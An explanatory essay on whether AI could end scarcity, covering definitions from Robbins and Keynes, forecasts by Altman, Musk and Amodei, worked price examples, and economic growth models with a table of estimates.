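# Post-scarcity through AI, and the odds given for a good outcome

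## What scarcity means and what it would be to end it

A post-scarcity economy is one that meets everyone's material needs with little or no human labour. Karl Marx sketched a version of the idea in the 1850s, and the writers of *Star Trek* later built a civilisation around it. In the 2020s it has become part of the case for artificial intelligence. If machines could do nearly all human work, including building more machines, then food, housing, medicine and most other things might become so cheap that nobody would have to earn a living. *Keynes, AI and the Punch Clock*, published by the Swiss think tank Avenir Suisse in June 2026, quotes Elon Musk, whose companies build both AI models and robots, as foreseeing a future in which "no job is needed".

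People who disagree about how likely AI is to end scarcity often have different outcomes in mind, so anyone estimating the odds first needs to define what ending scarcity would mean.

### Scarcity, price, cost and income

In ordinary speech "scarce" means rare. Economists use the word more broadly, mostly following the London professor Lionel Robbins. In his short book *An Essay on the Nature and Significance of Economic Science* (1932), Robbins described economics as the study of behaviour as "a relationship between ends and scarce means which have alternative uses". Susan Howson, in *The Origins of Lionel Robbins's Essay on the Nature and Significance of Economic Science*, writes that this is still the most widely used definition of economics.

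Means are scarce when they fall short of what people want and can be put to more than one use. Air fails the first condition, since one person's breathing leaves enough for everyone else. The manna in the Bible may fail the second. Robbins remarks that it may have been in short supply, but if the people who gathered it could neither trade it nor keep it for later, they had no decision to make about it. Time meets both conditions. Someone with too few hours to get all the bread and sleep she wants must give up some of one to have more of the other. Scarcity is having to make that trade-off, and it has little to do with being poor, since a billionaire with two invitations for the same evening faces it too.

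Because scarcity is a relation between wants and means, it could in principle end through fewer wants or greater means. Robbins allowed that there might be creatures with so few wants that every good was free to them. He thought scarcity was almost universal among human beings, and his plainest reason was that a day has only twenty-four hours, a limit that more production cannot change.

A price is the money a buyer gives for one unit of a good, and spending that money involves a trade-off. If a loaf costs £2 and a cinema ticket £10, someone who buys the ticket gives up the five loaves they could have bought instead. Price and scarcity usually go together, but not always. Space in a free museum can be scarce on a wet Sunday, when visitors have to queue to get in.

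Marginal cost is the cost of producing one more unit. A baker who has already paid the rent and heated the oven can add a loaf for some flour, a little gas and a few minutes' work. The marginal cost of an e-book is close to nothing, yet the publisher may still charge £10, so a low marginal cost does not guarantee a low price.

Real income is what a person's money will buy. A worwho earns £100 a day can buy fifty loaves at £2 each. If the price halves, she can buy a hundred, as if her wage had doubled. If she loses her wage and has no other income or savings, she can't buy any, even at a penny each. Falling prices enrich only people who have money to spend, and much of the argument about post-scarcity depends on this.

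### Three things the word can mean

Writers use "post-scarcity" to mean at least three things. The most modest is *met needs*, in which everyone has necessities such as food, shelter and medicine without having to work for them. A more ambitious meaning is *near-free goods*, in which most things cost about as little as a glass of tap water does in a rich city. The most ambitious is *no trade-offs*, in which there is enough of everything for every use at once, so nobody has to choose between uses.

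A country could meet everyone's needs in full and be no closer than any other to a life without trade-offs. Robots might farm, build and nurse, the government might share out what they produce, and people might work only if they liked to. But the government would still have to decide whether a valley becomes a reservoir or stays a park, and the electricity that runs a hospital could not also run a desalination plant. A resident with a free afternoon would have to choose between practising the cello and visiting her father. If Robbins was right that the limited hours in a day force people to make such choices, the country will never be free of trade-offs.

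A society can also meet everyone's needs without making goods nearly free, or the reverse. A state could feed and house everyone by taxing the owners of expensive machinery, even if nothing in the shops was especially cheap. Or nearly everything in the shops could cost pennies while rents stayed high and people without wages slept outdoors.

Anton Korinek, an economist at the University of Virginia who studies advanced AI, thinks "post-scarcity" is a misnomer, because economists call a resource scarce whenever its price is above zero. Even if AI goes well and output soars, Korinek expects resources to still have prices. There will be more of everything, but some things will still be worth more than others. Korinek prefers the term "material abundance", and argues that someone in 1800 would have found it inconceivable that people two centuries later would be twenty times richer. By the standards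 of 1800, today's rich countries are almost post-scarcity already. Many of the people who live in them would not say so, because goods still have prices and what people can have depends on their income relative to those prices.

This objection rules out post-scarcity if the term means a world without trade-offs. If it means near-free goods, the dispute is partly about degree, since a penny is a positive price but few people go hungry because they lack a penny. The objection does not apply if post-scarcity means that everyone's needs are met, because that definition concerns what people have, whatever things cost. The investor Albert Wenger, on the blog Continuations, defines scarcity by human needs instead of prices for much the same reason. Wenger says a society has "sufficiency" when it has the means to meet everyone's needs, even if it has not yet worked out how, and reserves "abundance"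 for meeting both needs and wants, a far larger and perhaps unlimited set.

Korinek's point about incomes still holds. Someone with no income cannot buy cheap goods, so even meeting people's needs requires some way to distribute the goods. Another problem with the needs-based definition, as the example of the visitor from 1800 shows, is that someone has to decide what counts as a need. If the list of needs grows as fast as output, no economy can ever meet them all.

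### Keynes's hundred-year forecast

The best-known attempt at an answer is *Economic Possibilities for our Grandchildren* by the British economist John Maynard Keynes (1930), which divides human needs into two classes. Absolute needs, such as food and warmth, are felt whatever one's neighbours have. Satisfying a relative need lifts a person above others. Keynes conceded that relative needs may be insatiable, because they rise with the general standard of living. But he thought absolute needs could be met, perhaps soon, to the point where people would rather spend their energies on something other than getting more.

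He argued from compound growth that the point was near. He estimated that in the four thousand years before 1700, the best periods had been at most twice as prosperous as the worst. After that, capital and invention began to build on themselves. Capital growing at 2% a year multiplies about seven and a half times in a century, and he put the growth of technical efficiency at more than 1% a year. He therefore predicted that living standards in what he called progressive countries would be four to eight times as high in a hundred years. That would require growth per person of only about 1.4% to 2.1% a year.

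Keynes concluded that the economic problem might be solved within a century, or at least be in sight of solution, if there were no important wars and no important increase in population. He thought people would then work perhaps fifteen hours a week, partly because they would be discontented with no work at all, and he proposed spreading the remaining work as widely as possible.

Keynes used "economic problem" to mean the struggle for subsistence. Robbins, writing two years later, used it to mean the problem of dividing limited time and resources between competing uses. The struggle for subsistence can end, but even people with plenty of food must choose between uses of their time as long as it is limited and they have more than one thing to do. Much of the later disagreement over whether scarcity can be abolished comes from people using one phrase for both problems.

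Keynes's income forecast has held up very well. The U.S. Bureau of Economic Analysis' *Real gross domestic product (chain-type quantity index)* (2026) rose from 5.557 in 1930 to 121.611 in 2025, so total American output grew almost twenty-two-fold after inflation. The population was 123.2 million in 1930, according to the bureau's *Population* (2026) series, and averaged 341.9 million in its quarterly figures for 2025. Output per person was therefore about 7.9 times its 1930 level, with five years of the forecast still to run. Starting from 1930 makes the growth look larger because the slump had already begun; starting from 1929 gives 7.1 times. In Britain, Crafts (2021), in *The 15-Hour Week*, found that output per person in 2011 was a little over five times its 1931 level, and Avenir Suisse puts Swiss income per head at about six times its 1930 level. Incomes grew this much even though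 a world war and a near-tripling of the American population meant that neither of Keynes's conditions was met.

But these are averages, which can rise a long way without most people's incomes keeping up. Friedman (2015), in *Work and Consumption in an Era of Unbalanced Technological Advance*, looked instead at the median American family. From 1947 to 2012 its income grew at a pace that would multiply it just over three and a half times in a century, short of even the bottom of Keynes's range. Nearly all of that growth came before 1973, when income rose 2.8% a year; afterwards it rose 0.3% a year. The later period includes the aftermath of the 2008 financial crisis, but ending it in 2007 raises the rate only to 0.6%, still too slow to double an income in a century. Friedman also notes that some of the extra output never reached households. Replacing worn-out and obsolete equipment and buildings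 took slightly less than 10% of American output in 1929 and nearly 16% in 2013, and defence took a larger share as well.

The fifteen-hour week has not arrived either, for reasons beyond the distribution of income. The record supports the claim that a rich economy can multiply its output per person seven or eight times in a lifetime. It gives much less support to the idea that such growth solves the economic problem, and anyone who expects AI to end scarcity through similar growth has to assume this too.

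### What was supposed to come after scarcity

Keynes expected scarcity to end gradually, as more and more people became free of economic necessity. He thought morals would then change too, and people would see the love of money as a mild illness. Others thought property and government would also have to change.

Marx set out his version in notebooks later published as the *Grundrisse*. He argued that machinery could cut the labour a society needs to a minimum and so free everyone's time for science and the arts. He did not expect this to happen under capitalism, which in his view depends on the surplus workers produce beyond what they need to live on. Workers would first have to bring the means of production into common ownership. As automation then advanced, a growing share of goods would be free.

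In *Post-Scarcity Anarchism*, the American anarchist Murray Bookchin (1971) argued that the machines needed to end scarcity already existed. He pointed to devices that could make other machines and declared that humanity stood "on the threshold of a post-scarcity society", insisting on the word "threshold". Scarcity, he argued, had provided the historical justification for private property, class rule, the patriarchal family and the state, and this justification lapsed once abundance was possible. He called for a society with no state or private property that would share goods according to need, rotate jobs and cut working time drastically. Bookchin thought equating post-scarcity with a large quantity of goods was as absurd as equating a living organism with a large quantity of chemicals. He also criticised orthodox Marxists, whose workers' state and nationalised industry would, he thought,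 preserve hierarchy under another name.

It is hard to see what evidence could count against Bookchin's claim, because it is about what technology makes possible, and a possibility can go unused for a very long time. American output has more than quadrupled since 1971, by the U.S. Bureau of Economic Analysis index, and no stateless society has followed, but Bookchin could reply that the old institutions are still in the way.

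In *Star Trek*, abundance depends on the replicator, a machine that turns energy into matter on request. People on Earth have given up money by the 22nd century, though other species, such as the Ferengi, still trade for profit. Captain Picard explains in one of the films that people now work to better themselves and the rest of humanity. People's needs are met and goods are nearly free, but trade-offs remain because Picard's ship can answer only one distress call at a time.

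### Putting a probability on a future that happens once

Keynes attached conditions to his forecast but no probability, so we cannot tell how sure he was. People now give probabilities for the future of AI, such as an 80% chance that it "turns out well". Such a number is a credence, a probability that expresses how strongly a person believes something. It cannot be a frequency, because history will run only once. A bet gives a credence a definite meaning. Someone whose credence is 80% should think £80 a fair price for a ticket that pays £100 if AI turns out well and nothing if it does not. The bet cannot be settled unless buyer and seller agree on what "well" means. The same person might consistently give 90% if it means that humanity survives and 40% if it means that everyone's needs are met without anyone having to work. The outcome alone cannot prove an 80% credence wrong, just as one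 dry day does not refute a forecast of an 80% chance of rain.

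## How machine labour could lower the cost of goods

Much of what a shopper pays for is somebody's work. The price of a loaf covers the baker's wages, and also those of the miller, the lorry driver and the people who built the oven. If machines could do all this work for far less than people charge, the loaf could become much cheaper, and so could nearly everything else. The case that AI will make most goods nearly free rests on five premises:

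1. AI can do the cognitive work that people now do, and do it for less.
2. Robots can do the physical work.
3. Machines can build and maintain other machines, so the machines themselves become cheap.
4. As labour costs shrink, the cost of a good falls towards the cost of the energy, materials and land that go into it.
5. Competition makes sellers pass the savings on to buyers.

Machine labour could lower the cost of only some goods and services. For example, robots that can stack shelves but not mend pipes would make groceries cheaper without lowering the price of plumbing.

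### Altman, Musk and Amodei

Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, set out most of the argument in *Moore's Law for Everything* (2021). The title refers to the trend of computer chips doubling in power about every two years at the same price. Altman pictured robots building a house on land the buyer already owns, using materials they mine and process nearby with solar power. The house would cost about as much as hiring the robots, which would be cheap to hire if other robots had made them. He imagined the prices of housing, food, clothing and education halving every two years for decades.

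The land in this example costs nothing only because the buyer already has it. Altman wrote in *Three Observations* (2025) that many prices would eventually fall dramatically, while those of land and luxury goods might rise even more dramatically. A few months later, in *The Gentle Singularity*, he described intelligence and energy as the long-standing limits on human progress. He expected both to become abundant in the 2030s, and thought that with good governance people could then, in theory, have anything else.

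Elon Musk puts more weight on robots. His car company, Tesla, is developing a humanoid called Optimus. In February 2026 he told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that AI without a body can do no more than a person at a computer. Robots would remove that limit. Musk says a robot's usefulness is roughly the intelligence of its software times the power of its chips times its dexterity, so doubling all three would make it eight times as useful. He expects all three to grow exponentially, and the robots to start building more robots. According to Fortune (2026), he told The Economist that money will not matter by 2036.

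Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, is more cautious. In *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), he imagined millions of copies of an AI smarter than a Nobel prizewinner in most fields and asked what would limit them. Extra intelligence helps little where something else is in short supply, just as extra pilots help little in an air force that has run out of planes. Experiments on living cells take time, some systems are too chaotic to predict, and laws, habits and physics impose further limits. Amodei thinks intelligence can overcome many of these limits but never all of them, and he is less confident that AI can deliver economic growth than that it can invent new technologies.

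All three men run companies that stand to gain if people believe them. Amodei admits that AI companies which talk up the benefits can sound like propagandists. Belsunces Gonçalves (2025), in *Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence*, goes further and calls the industry's promises "deep hype", meaning that they lie so far in the future that hardly anyone can check them now. That is a fair complaint about the end of scarcity, but it applies less well to the individual premises, some of which are already being tested in offices and factories.

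### What cheap labour does to a price

Suppose a good sells for £100, of which £60 pays for labour, £10 for raw resources and £30 for inputs from other firms, such as parts and packaging. The prices of those inputs divide up in the same way. If labour became 90% cheaper everywhere, the £60 would fall to £6, which alone would cut the price to £46.

The suppliers' costs have fallen as well, however. Once their prices also drop to 46% of the old level, the £30 of inputs costs £13.80 and the good sells for £29.80. This makes the inputs cheaper again, and so on in ever smaller steps. If *p* is the final price as a fraction of the old one, then

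*p* = 0.06 + 0.1 + 0.3*p*

which gives 0.7*p* = 0.16, so *p* is about 0.23. The good ends up costing about £23.

If labour were free, the 0.06 for labour would disappear and the price would be about £14. All of that would be the cost of raw resources, with £10 for those the maker buys directly and about £4 for those used to make the inputs. A 99% cut in labour costs brings the price to about £15, only £8 lower than a 90% cut does. A price that halved every two years, as in Altman's vision, would reach £14 in less than six years. It could keep halving for decades only if resources also became cheaper.

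Most of the possible saving in this example depends on robots. If a third of the labour is desk work and the rest is physical, and AI makes only the desk work 90% cheaper, the price falls to about £74. For a good like this one, software alone therefore delivers about a third of the possible saving. Cost structures vary, though, and a tax return takes far more desk work than a brick does.

### Work at a computer

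In *Three Observations*, Altman wrote that the cost of using AI at a given level of ability was falling about tenfold a year. He noted that the price per token (a short piece of text) fell about 150-fold between GPT-4 in early 2023 and GPT-4o in mid-2024. He expects the cost of intelligence to end up close to the cost of the electricity it uses. By his figure, an average ChatGPT query used about 0.34 watt-hours in 2025, so one kilowatt-hour would power nearly three thousand queries. An AI agent that works on a task for hours uses much more electricity than a single query, but that electricity would still cost far less than a professional's wages.

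The agents of late 2026 often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. When Amodei wrote *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026), models were already writing all or almost all of the code for some people, including engineers at Anthropic. Two years earlier, they could barely complete a single line. Programmers are well paid, so AI is already doing some expensive cognitive work.

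Most office work, though, has no test as quick as running code to see whether it works. If a lawyer has to read every contract that an AI drafts, the price still includes the lawyer's time. People may need to check less as the models improve. Amodei argues that developers fix nearly every weakness quickly, often within a few months, by collecting tasks that a model does badly and training the next model on them.

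In January 2026 Musk said AI could probably already do half or more of all jobs "short of shaping atoms", as Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reported in *Elon Musk says saving for retirement is irrelevant*. A month later he told Patel he would be surprised if AI could not do everything a person does at a computer by the end of the year. The evidence from late 2026 supports only the weaker claim that AI can do many of the tasks in such jobs. An employer who automates half of a job's tasks still has to pay someone to do the rest.

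Forecasts of when AI will be able to do the rest vary widely. In 2024 Amodei thought AI smarter than a Nobel prizewinner in most fields could arrive as early as 2026, though it might take much longer. He noted that many people doubt anyone will build it soon, and some doubt anyone ever will.

In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei suspects that AI will be technically able to do most or all jobs in much less than five years. *Kurzweilomics Revisited* (2026), an essay from the think tank Foundation for American Innovation (FAI), cites a model that predicts fully automated coders by 2031. It also cites the forecasting site Metaculus, which gives a date of 2033 for "strong AGI". AGI, or artificial general intelligence, usually means AI that can match people at any cognitive task.

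These forecasts differ in scope. Coding is a single occupation, and AI is unusually good at it, so AI could take it over years before it masters the profession hardest to automate. People who study the question closely also disagree about how soon the first premise will hold in full. FAI notes that some analysts think AGI still needs one or two breakthroughs, perhaps in long-term memory and continual learning. Most leading researchers and industry figures seem confident of solving these problems within a decade.

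### Work with the hands

A robot saves money if it costs less per hour of useful work than a person does. A robot that costs $30,000, lasts three years and works 5,000 hours a year costs $2 an hour before electricity, repairs and supervision. If it replaces a worker who costs $20 an hour, the saving is close to the 90% in the example. If it works at half the worker's speed, the saving drops to 80%. If it also runs only a single shift of 2,000 hours a year, it costs $10 for each hour of human work it replaces, and the saving drops to 50%. This is one reason Musk thinks the best early use for robots is in operations that run day and night.

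Humanoid robots' limited abilities may be a bigger obstacle than the price of the hardware. Patel mentioned Chinese humanoids that sell for about $6,000 or $13,000. Musk replied that these lack the intelligence and dexterity Optimus will have, and that Optimus will cost more, but not a lot more. He said the hand is harder to engineer than all the robot's other electromechanical parts combined.

Training is difficult too. Tesla could learn from the millions of cars its customers were already driving, but nobody will buy a robot that does not yet work. Musk proposes having at least 10,000 robots practise tasks in the real world while millions more practise in simulation. John Collison, who joined Patel for the interview, pointed out that impressive demonstrations of self-driving cars came about ten years before the services began to spread.

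Machines that look nothing like people already do a lot of physical work. Amodei gives manufacturing as an example, and expects driving to follow soon. A production line is relatively easy for a robot because the same parts turn up in the same positions all day. Even there, small failure rates add up. If a job had ten steps and the robot succeeded at each one 96% of the time, it would finish without a mistake only about two times in three, and someone would have to deal with the rest.

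Musk expects general-purpose AI to help direct the robots. He told Patel that Grok, the AI model from his company xAI, could organise a group of Optimus robots and assign them tasks in building a factory. Each robot would still have to carry out its own task, and some tasks vary far more than others. A plumber, for example, has to find leaks in unfamiliar houses.

For the near future, Musk guessed that the third version of Optimus could do 10–20% of the human work in a Tesla factory, perhaps more, and said Tesla would go on hiring people. Altman wrote in 2025 that robots able to do real-world tasks might arrive in 2027. In 2024 Amodei thought people would probably keep an advantage in physical work for a significant time. By 2026 he was less sure. He argued that powerful AI would speed up the design of robots and then operate them, so physical jobs would protect workers for some time, but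 perhaps not long.

### Machines that make machines

In the £100 example, the price of robots stayed the same. If robots also do the work of making robots, hiring them gets cheaper too. Suppose robots have the same cost structure as the good, and their hire charge moves in line with their price. The labour term then shrinks from 0.06 to 0.06*p*, and the final price is about £16 instead of £23. That is close to the £14 floor, but most of the fall from £100 happens even if robots don't get cheaper. Prices therefore depend more on whether robots can do the work than on whether they can make more robots. Their ability to make more robots matters much more for how many there are, and so for how fast output can grow.

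In Altman's account of how this might begin, people would make the first million humanoid robots in the ordinary way. Those robots would then run the whole supply chain, from mining minerals to driving trucks and operating factories, to produce more robots, chip plants and data centres.

Patel noticed that Musk's version was circular, because making a million robots takes the kind of manufacturing capacity that the robots are supposed to provide. Musk thought a small number of robots could start building more robots fairly quickly, but he expected a slow start because Tesla designed the motors, gears and sensors in Optimus from scratch and no established suppliers make them. In January he had predicted that early production would be "agonizingly slow", as Quiroz-Gutierrez reported in *Elon Musk predicts ‘agonizingly slow’ Cybercab and Optimus rollout*.

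The loop also has to be nearly complete to get the full effect. If machines did nine-tenths of all labour for nothing and people did the last tenth at today's wages, the good would still cost £23, the same as if all labour had become 90% cheaper. Repairs could well be part of that last tenth, because machines break in ways their designers did not foresee.

### Energy, materials and land

The £14 floor assumes that resource prices stay the same, but they could rise or fall. If robots and better solar panels halved them, the floor would fall to £7. But cheap labour would also let people make much more, and they might then bid against each other for the same copper and sites. If that doubled resource prices, the floor would be £29, and the good with 90% cheaper labour would cost £37.

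When Musk called Optimus an "infinite money glitch", Collison objected that production needs more than labour, and that land or copper might run short. Musk conceded that output would not be infinite, but thought it could grow by many orders of magnitude. He estimated that harnessing a millionth of the sun's energy would support an economy roughly 100,000 times the size of today's.

This is a good answer about energy in the very long run. It does little to address the supply of copper in the 2030s, and it doesn't apply to building plots in central London, because more sunlight won't create more land there. Tesla's *Master Plan Part IV* (2025) goes further than Musk did in conversation, stating that "Growth is infinite" and that better technology can remedy shortages of resources. Technology has often done this by helping people find new deposits or cheaper substitutes. The plan also calls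 time "our most limited resource", but doesn't explain how technology could remedy that shortage.

### Whether buyers would get the savings

A baker whose costs fall from £1.80 a loaf to 40p has no immediate reason to stop charging £2. The price falls when a second baker with the same machines charges £1.50, and then a third charges £1. The last premise therefore holds only if rivals can get the machines and enter the market.

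AI has features that make this less certain. Zeytoon-Nejad (2026), in *AI and the Economy*, points out that a model costs a great deal to develop and very little to copy, and that it often improves as more people use it. The largest firm can then spread its development costs over the most customers while also having the best product, which makes it hard for newcomers to compete. Even without a monopoly, a firm has to charge more than the marginal cost of each use to recover what it spent on development, and the fewer competitors it has, the further above that cost it can set its price.

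Small gaps between price and cost add up along a supply chain, because each firm adds its margin to inputs whose prices already include other firms' margins. If labour in the £100 example becomes 90% cheaper but every firm can now charge 50% more than its costs, the final price is about £44 instead of £23.

So far the AI industry has behaved more as optimists would hope. The price per token was cut 150-fold in about a year and a half, which a company with no serious rivals would have had little reason to do. But competition between AI developers does not guarantee competition between the hospitals, landlords and railways that use their products.

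Regulation can also keep prices higher than they would otherwise be with machine labour, by restricting who may sell something or by requiring steps that take human time. If the law says that a doctor must sign every prescription, patients still have to pay for a doctor even when an AI can diagnose them for pennies. Amodei thinks that clinical trials involve a lot of unnecessary delay, and that regulation or misplaced fear has held back nuclear power and supersonic flight. Altman observed in 2021 that televisions and computers had become cheaper in America over the previous two decades, while housing, health care and higher education had become much more expensive. Governments regulate the last three heavily, though the increases may have other causes. All three also use a lot of labour, so cheap machine labour could make a large difference to their prices.

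Rules can adapt, and many protect people from real dangers. In *Rapid Construction Techniques*, Vernon considers robot crews that could build houses very quickly. Today's inspection system could not keep up. But about 200 times fewer sites would be active at any moment, so a city might be able to afford a full-time inspector for each crew, or have a small team at City Hall watch video from the robots and order corrections on the spot. Vernon also identifies customers as a bottleneck, because they may still change the plans during construction.

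## How fast output could grow, and what could hold it back

Robots that make robots would lower prices only a little further than robots alone would, but they could multiply far faster than people can. Forecasts of very rapid growth start from that possibility. Charles Jones notes in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (2026) that American growth has stayed at roughly 2% a year for 150 years. Output takes 35 years to double at that rate, but it would double in less than three years at the 30% a year that some AI researchers think possible.

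### When production needs people

Economists write *Y* = *F*(*K*, *L*) to say that an economy's output, *Y*, depends on how much capital, *K*, and labour, *L*, it uses. Capital includes machines, buildings and computers. *F* is called the production function. Trammell and Korinek (2023), in *Economic Growth under Transformative AI*, make the usual assumption that doubling both inputs doubles output. For example, adding a second bakery with the same equipment and number of bakers as the first would double the number of loaves.

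Doubling a bakery's ovens without adding bakers produces much less than twice the bread, because the same bakers have to run between them. In a common textbook model, eight times as much capital with the same workforce produces only twice as much output, but wear and tear goes up eightfold. As capital piles up, replacing worn-out machines takes a growing share of output, until it uses up everything the economy saves. Output then stops rising unless technology makes each worker more productive.

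If machines can do every job, adding machines also adds workers, so eight times the capital gives eight times the output. The production function becomes *Y* = *AK*, where *A* is what one unit of capital produces in a year. Suppose people invest a fraction *s* of output, and a fraction *d* of capital wears out each year. Capital then gains *sAK* and loses *dK*, so capital and output both grow at the rate

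*sA* − *d*

for as long as those three numbers stay the same.

Growth in a fully automated economy could be modest or enormous. If people invest 30% of output, a machine takes three years to produce output worth its own price, and capital depreciates by 5% a year, the economy grows about 5% a year. If they invest 50%, a machine takes one year, and depreciation is 10%, growth is 40%. Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, represent today's American economy with an investment rate of 20%, capital worth two and a half years of output, and depreciation of 5%. Those values give growth of only 3%, even if machines alone could produce as much per dollar of capital as machines and people now produce together. Explosive growth therefore requires full automation and either machines that earn back their price quickly or a much higher investment rate.

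Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Explosive growth from AI automation*, estimated how cheap AI workers would have to be for world output to grow more than 30% in a year, which they call explosive growth. In their simplest model, which assumes no technical progress, a society that saves a fifth of its income reaches that rate if the computing equipment for one AI worker costs no more than about $15,000. They put the actual cost at about $15,000 too, based on chip prices at the time and a guess at how much computation a human brain performs, so growth would only just be explosive. If an AI worker cost twice as much, the society would have to save nearly a third of its income. That cost estimate leaves out robot bodies, which many jobs would need.

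### When machines also do the research

Research raises *A*. Every factory can use the same improved design at once, which is not true of a new machine. An economy that doubles its machines and its research therefore gets the extra machines' output plus whatever the new ideas add.

Aghion, Jones and Jones model this loop in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*. If machines make all the goods and new ideas arrive at a steady pace, the growth rate rises every year. If machines also do all the research, extra output allows more research, which raises output again, and output in the model becomes infinite by a definite date. In a real economy, something the model leaves out, such as energy, would limit output long before that date.

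The loop weakens as ideas become harder to find. Erdil and Besiroglu use an estimate by the economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues, implying that doubling research spending eventually raises the level of technology by about 25% (a factor of 2^0.32). In their model, growth explodes if *b* + 0.32 is greater than 1, where *b* measures the return to capital and *b* = 1 means that doubling capital doubles output.

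With *b* = 1, doubling both capital and research multiplies output by about 2.5. If the first doubling of output took ten years, the next would take eight and the one after that a little over six, and infinitely many doublings would fit into about fifty years. With *b* = 0.5, perhaps because land was running short, doubling both would multiply output by less than 1.8. Each doubling of output would take longer than the last, and the growth rate would fall towards zero. If the sum were exactly 1, growth would stay steady.

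Jones and Tonetti reduce a more detailed model to a similar test. They assume that the share of tasks needing people shrinks towards zero without ever reaching it. Growth explodes if their measure of feedback is above 1, and levels off if it is below 1 and the population grows at a steady rate. The measure is 0.95 if machines keep improving as fast as they have across American private business, and 2.06 if they improve as fast as in the computer industry. Since 0.95 is so close to 1, a small error in the inputs could change the result. Growth could also level off at a high rate. If the population grows 1% a year, their formula gives an eventual rate of about 19%, though the economy would not reach it until long after 2100.

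AI is already doing some research. *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy* (Carollo, Crane and colleagues, 2026) mentions the solution of the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow, alongside AI's uses in protein research and programming. But most science, unlike mathematics, needs a laboratory. The National Bureau of Economic Research (NBER) asked contributors to a volume on transformative AI to assume that millions of AI systems as able as the brightest people already existed. According to the volume's introduction, *The Economics of Transformative AI* by Agrawal, Brynjolfsson and Korinek, Benjamin Jones found that physical experiments, regulatory approval and slow adoption would still limit innovation. He also found that an AI able to do a broad range of research tasks would matter more than one brilliant at a few.

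### Weak links

Charles Jones describes tasks that hold back the rest of production as "weak links". Suppose that providing houses takes two tasks, design and construction, and that the elasticity of substitution between them is 0.5, so extra designs are a poor replacement for builders. If *D* and *C* are the amounts of design and construction, and design has weight *a*, output is

*Y* = 1 / (*a*/*D* + (1 − *a*)/*C*)

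If *D* and *C* both start at 1, *Y* is also 1. If AI then supplies unlimited designs, the term *a*/*D* falls to zero and output rises to 1/(1 − *a*). Output therefore doubles if design has half the weight, but rises by only about 5% if design has a twentieth of the weight.

Jones and Tonetti apply the same reasoning to the whole economy, using each task's share of costs as its weight. Software is about 2% of American GDP, so unlimited free software would add about 2% to output at an elasticity of 0.5. Unlimited output from all cognitive work, which they put at a third of GDP, would raise total output by half at an elasticity of 0.5, but by less than a fifth at 0.3, the value they prefer. At 0.75 total output would more than triple, and at 1 it would have no limit.

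Most of the gains come from the last few tasks. If the elasticity of substitution between tasks is 0.3, unlimited output in tasks that make up 95% of costs multiplies total output by about 3.6. Raising that share to 99% doubles the total again, and the limit disappears only at 100%. Jones and Tonetti's examples of tasks that may need people for decades include sitting up with a confused dementia patient and rewiring an old building.

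Spending patterns have a similar effect, known as Baumol's cost disease after the economist William Baumol, who described it in 1967. When machines make food much cheaper, people spend more of their money on things that are slow to improve rather than eating proportionally more. Those things come to dominate the economy and its growth rate. In one simulation by Aghion and colleagues, machines take over a fixed fraction of the remaining human tasks every year until they do almost everything. Growth still settles at a steady rate, and automated goods stay at about a third of GDP because they are so cheap.

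Computing has followed this pattern so far. The blog Conversable Economist (2026) quotes Jones's observation that the computing power on an ordinary desk is now about 100 million times that of the best machines of the early 1970s, but the person using it is nowhere near 100 million times more productive.

Jones and Tonetti calculate that if American businesses had automated no more tasks after 1950, productivity would have grown 87% less by 2023. To get this figure, they used ChatGPT's Deep Research tool to estimate which tasks machines had taken over and when, a measurement they call "heroic".

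A task stops being a weak link once a machine can do it well and cheaply, and much of the dispute is about when that will happen. The blog Bayesian Investor (2026) finds much of Jones's reasoning sensible but forecasts growth of at least 30% a year by 2040, because it expects automation sooner than Jones does.

### The estimates side by side

Estimates of how much output AI could add range from less than 2% over ten years to more than 30% in a single year. Several of the higher estimates come from GATE, a simulation by the research group Epoch AI that links investment in computing to automation and growth (*GATE*, 2025). *AI and explosive growth redux* (Potlogea and Ho, 2025) discusses its results. *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?* (Moll and Imas, 2026) takes a middle position, and *How AI could boost global growth* (Financial Express) reports estimates from the IMF and the OECD.

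| Who estimated it | Estimate | Period or condition |
|---|---|---|
| Daron Acemoglu in 2024, cited by Potlogea and Ho | Less than 2% added to American GDP in total | Ten years |
| IMF, cited by Financial Express | Up to 0.5 points added to annual world growth | Medium term, if adoption is effective |
| OECD, cited by Financial Express | 0.4 to 1.2 points added to annual productivity growth | Member countries |
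| Jones and Tonetti, machines improving at the historical pace | Growth of 2.5% a year | By 2075 |
| Moll and Imas | Growth of 4–5% a year as a reasonable baseline | Next 10 to 15 years |
| Jones and Tonetti, machines improving as fast as in the computer industry | Growth of nearly 10% a year | By 2040 |
| GATE with extra obstacles, in Potlogea and Ho | Growth of 12% a year | When AI has automated 40% of tasks |
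| GATE with default settings, in Potlogea and Ho | Growth that may exceed 20% a year | When AI has automated 30% of tasks |
| Erdil and Besiroglu | Growth above 30% a year, with about even odds | By the end of the century |

GATE includes weak links and still produces rapid growth from partial automation, partly because its default elasticity is about 0.6, twice the value Jones and Tonetti use. The speed of automation also matters. At an elasticity of 0.6, the weak-links formula implies that unlimited output in tasks with 30% of the weight would raise total output by roughly 73%. That is growth of 20% a year if spread over three years, but less than 2% a year over thirty. A fast rollout can therefore produce a short period of very rapid growth even if many tasks still need people.

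Potlogea and Ho call GATE's default forecast of 23% growth in 2027 far too aggressive to be plausible. The model also implies that the world should have invested $25 trillion in AI in 2025, but annual AI investment is only now approaching $1 trillion, according to Mukherjee's *The AI productivity boom has begun*. Adding obstacles such as uncertain returns and workers who cannot change jobs slows growth, but the model still reaches explosive growth at around full automation. Potlogea and Ho conclude that nobody should be nearly certain either way.

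Acemoglu, an economist at MIT, reached his low figure by multiplying the share of tasks that AI would affect by the average saving on those tasks. In 2024, Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel put different inputs into the same formula and found that AI would add 0.7 percentage points a year to productivity growth, compared with less than 0.1 in Acemoglu's forecast. The MIT Stone Center, which Acemoglu helps to direct, still presented both forecasts on its web page *Forecasting the Impacts of AI on Productivity* in November 2026 and attributed the gap to the inputs. Those inputs date from before AI agents could finish a day's programming, and the formula leaves out the research loop, so it is a better guide to what the AI of 2024 could save than to what AI might do by the 2030s.

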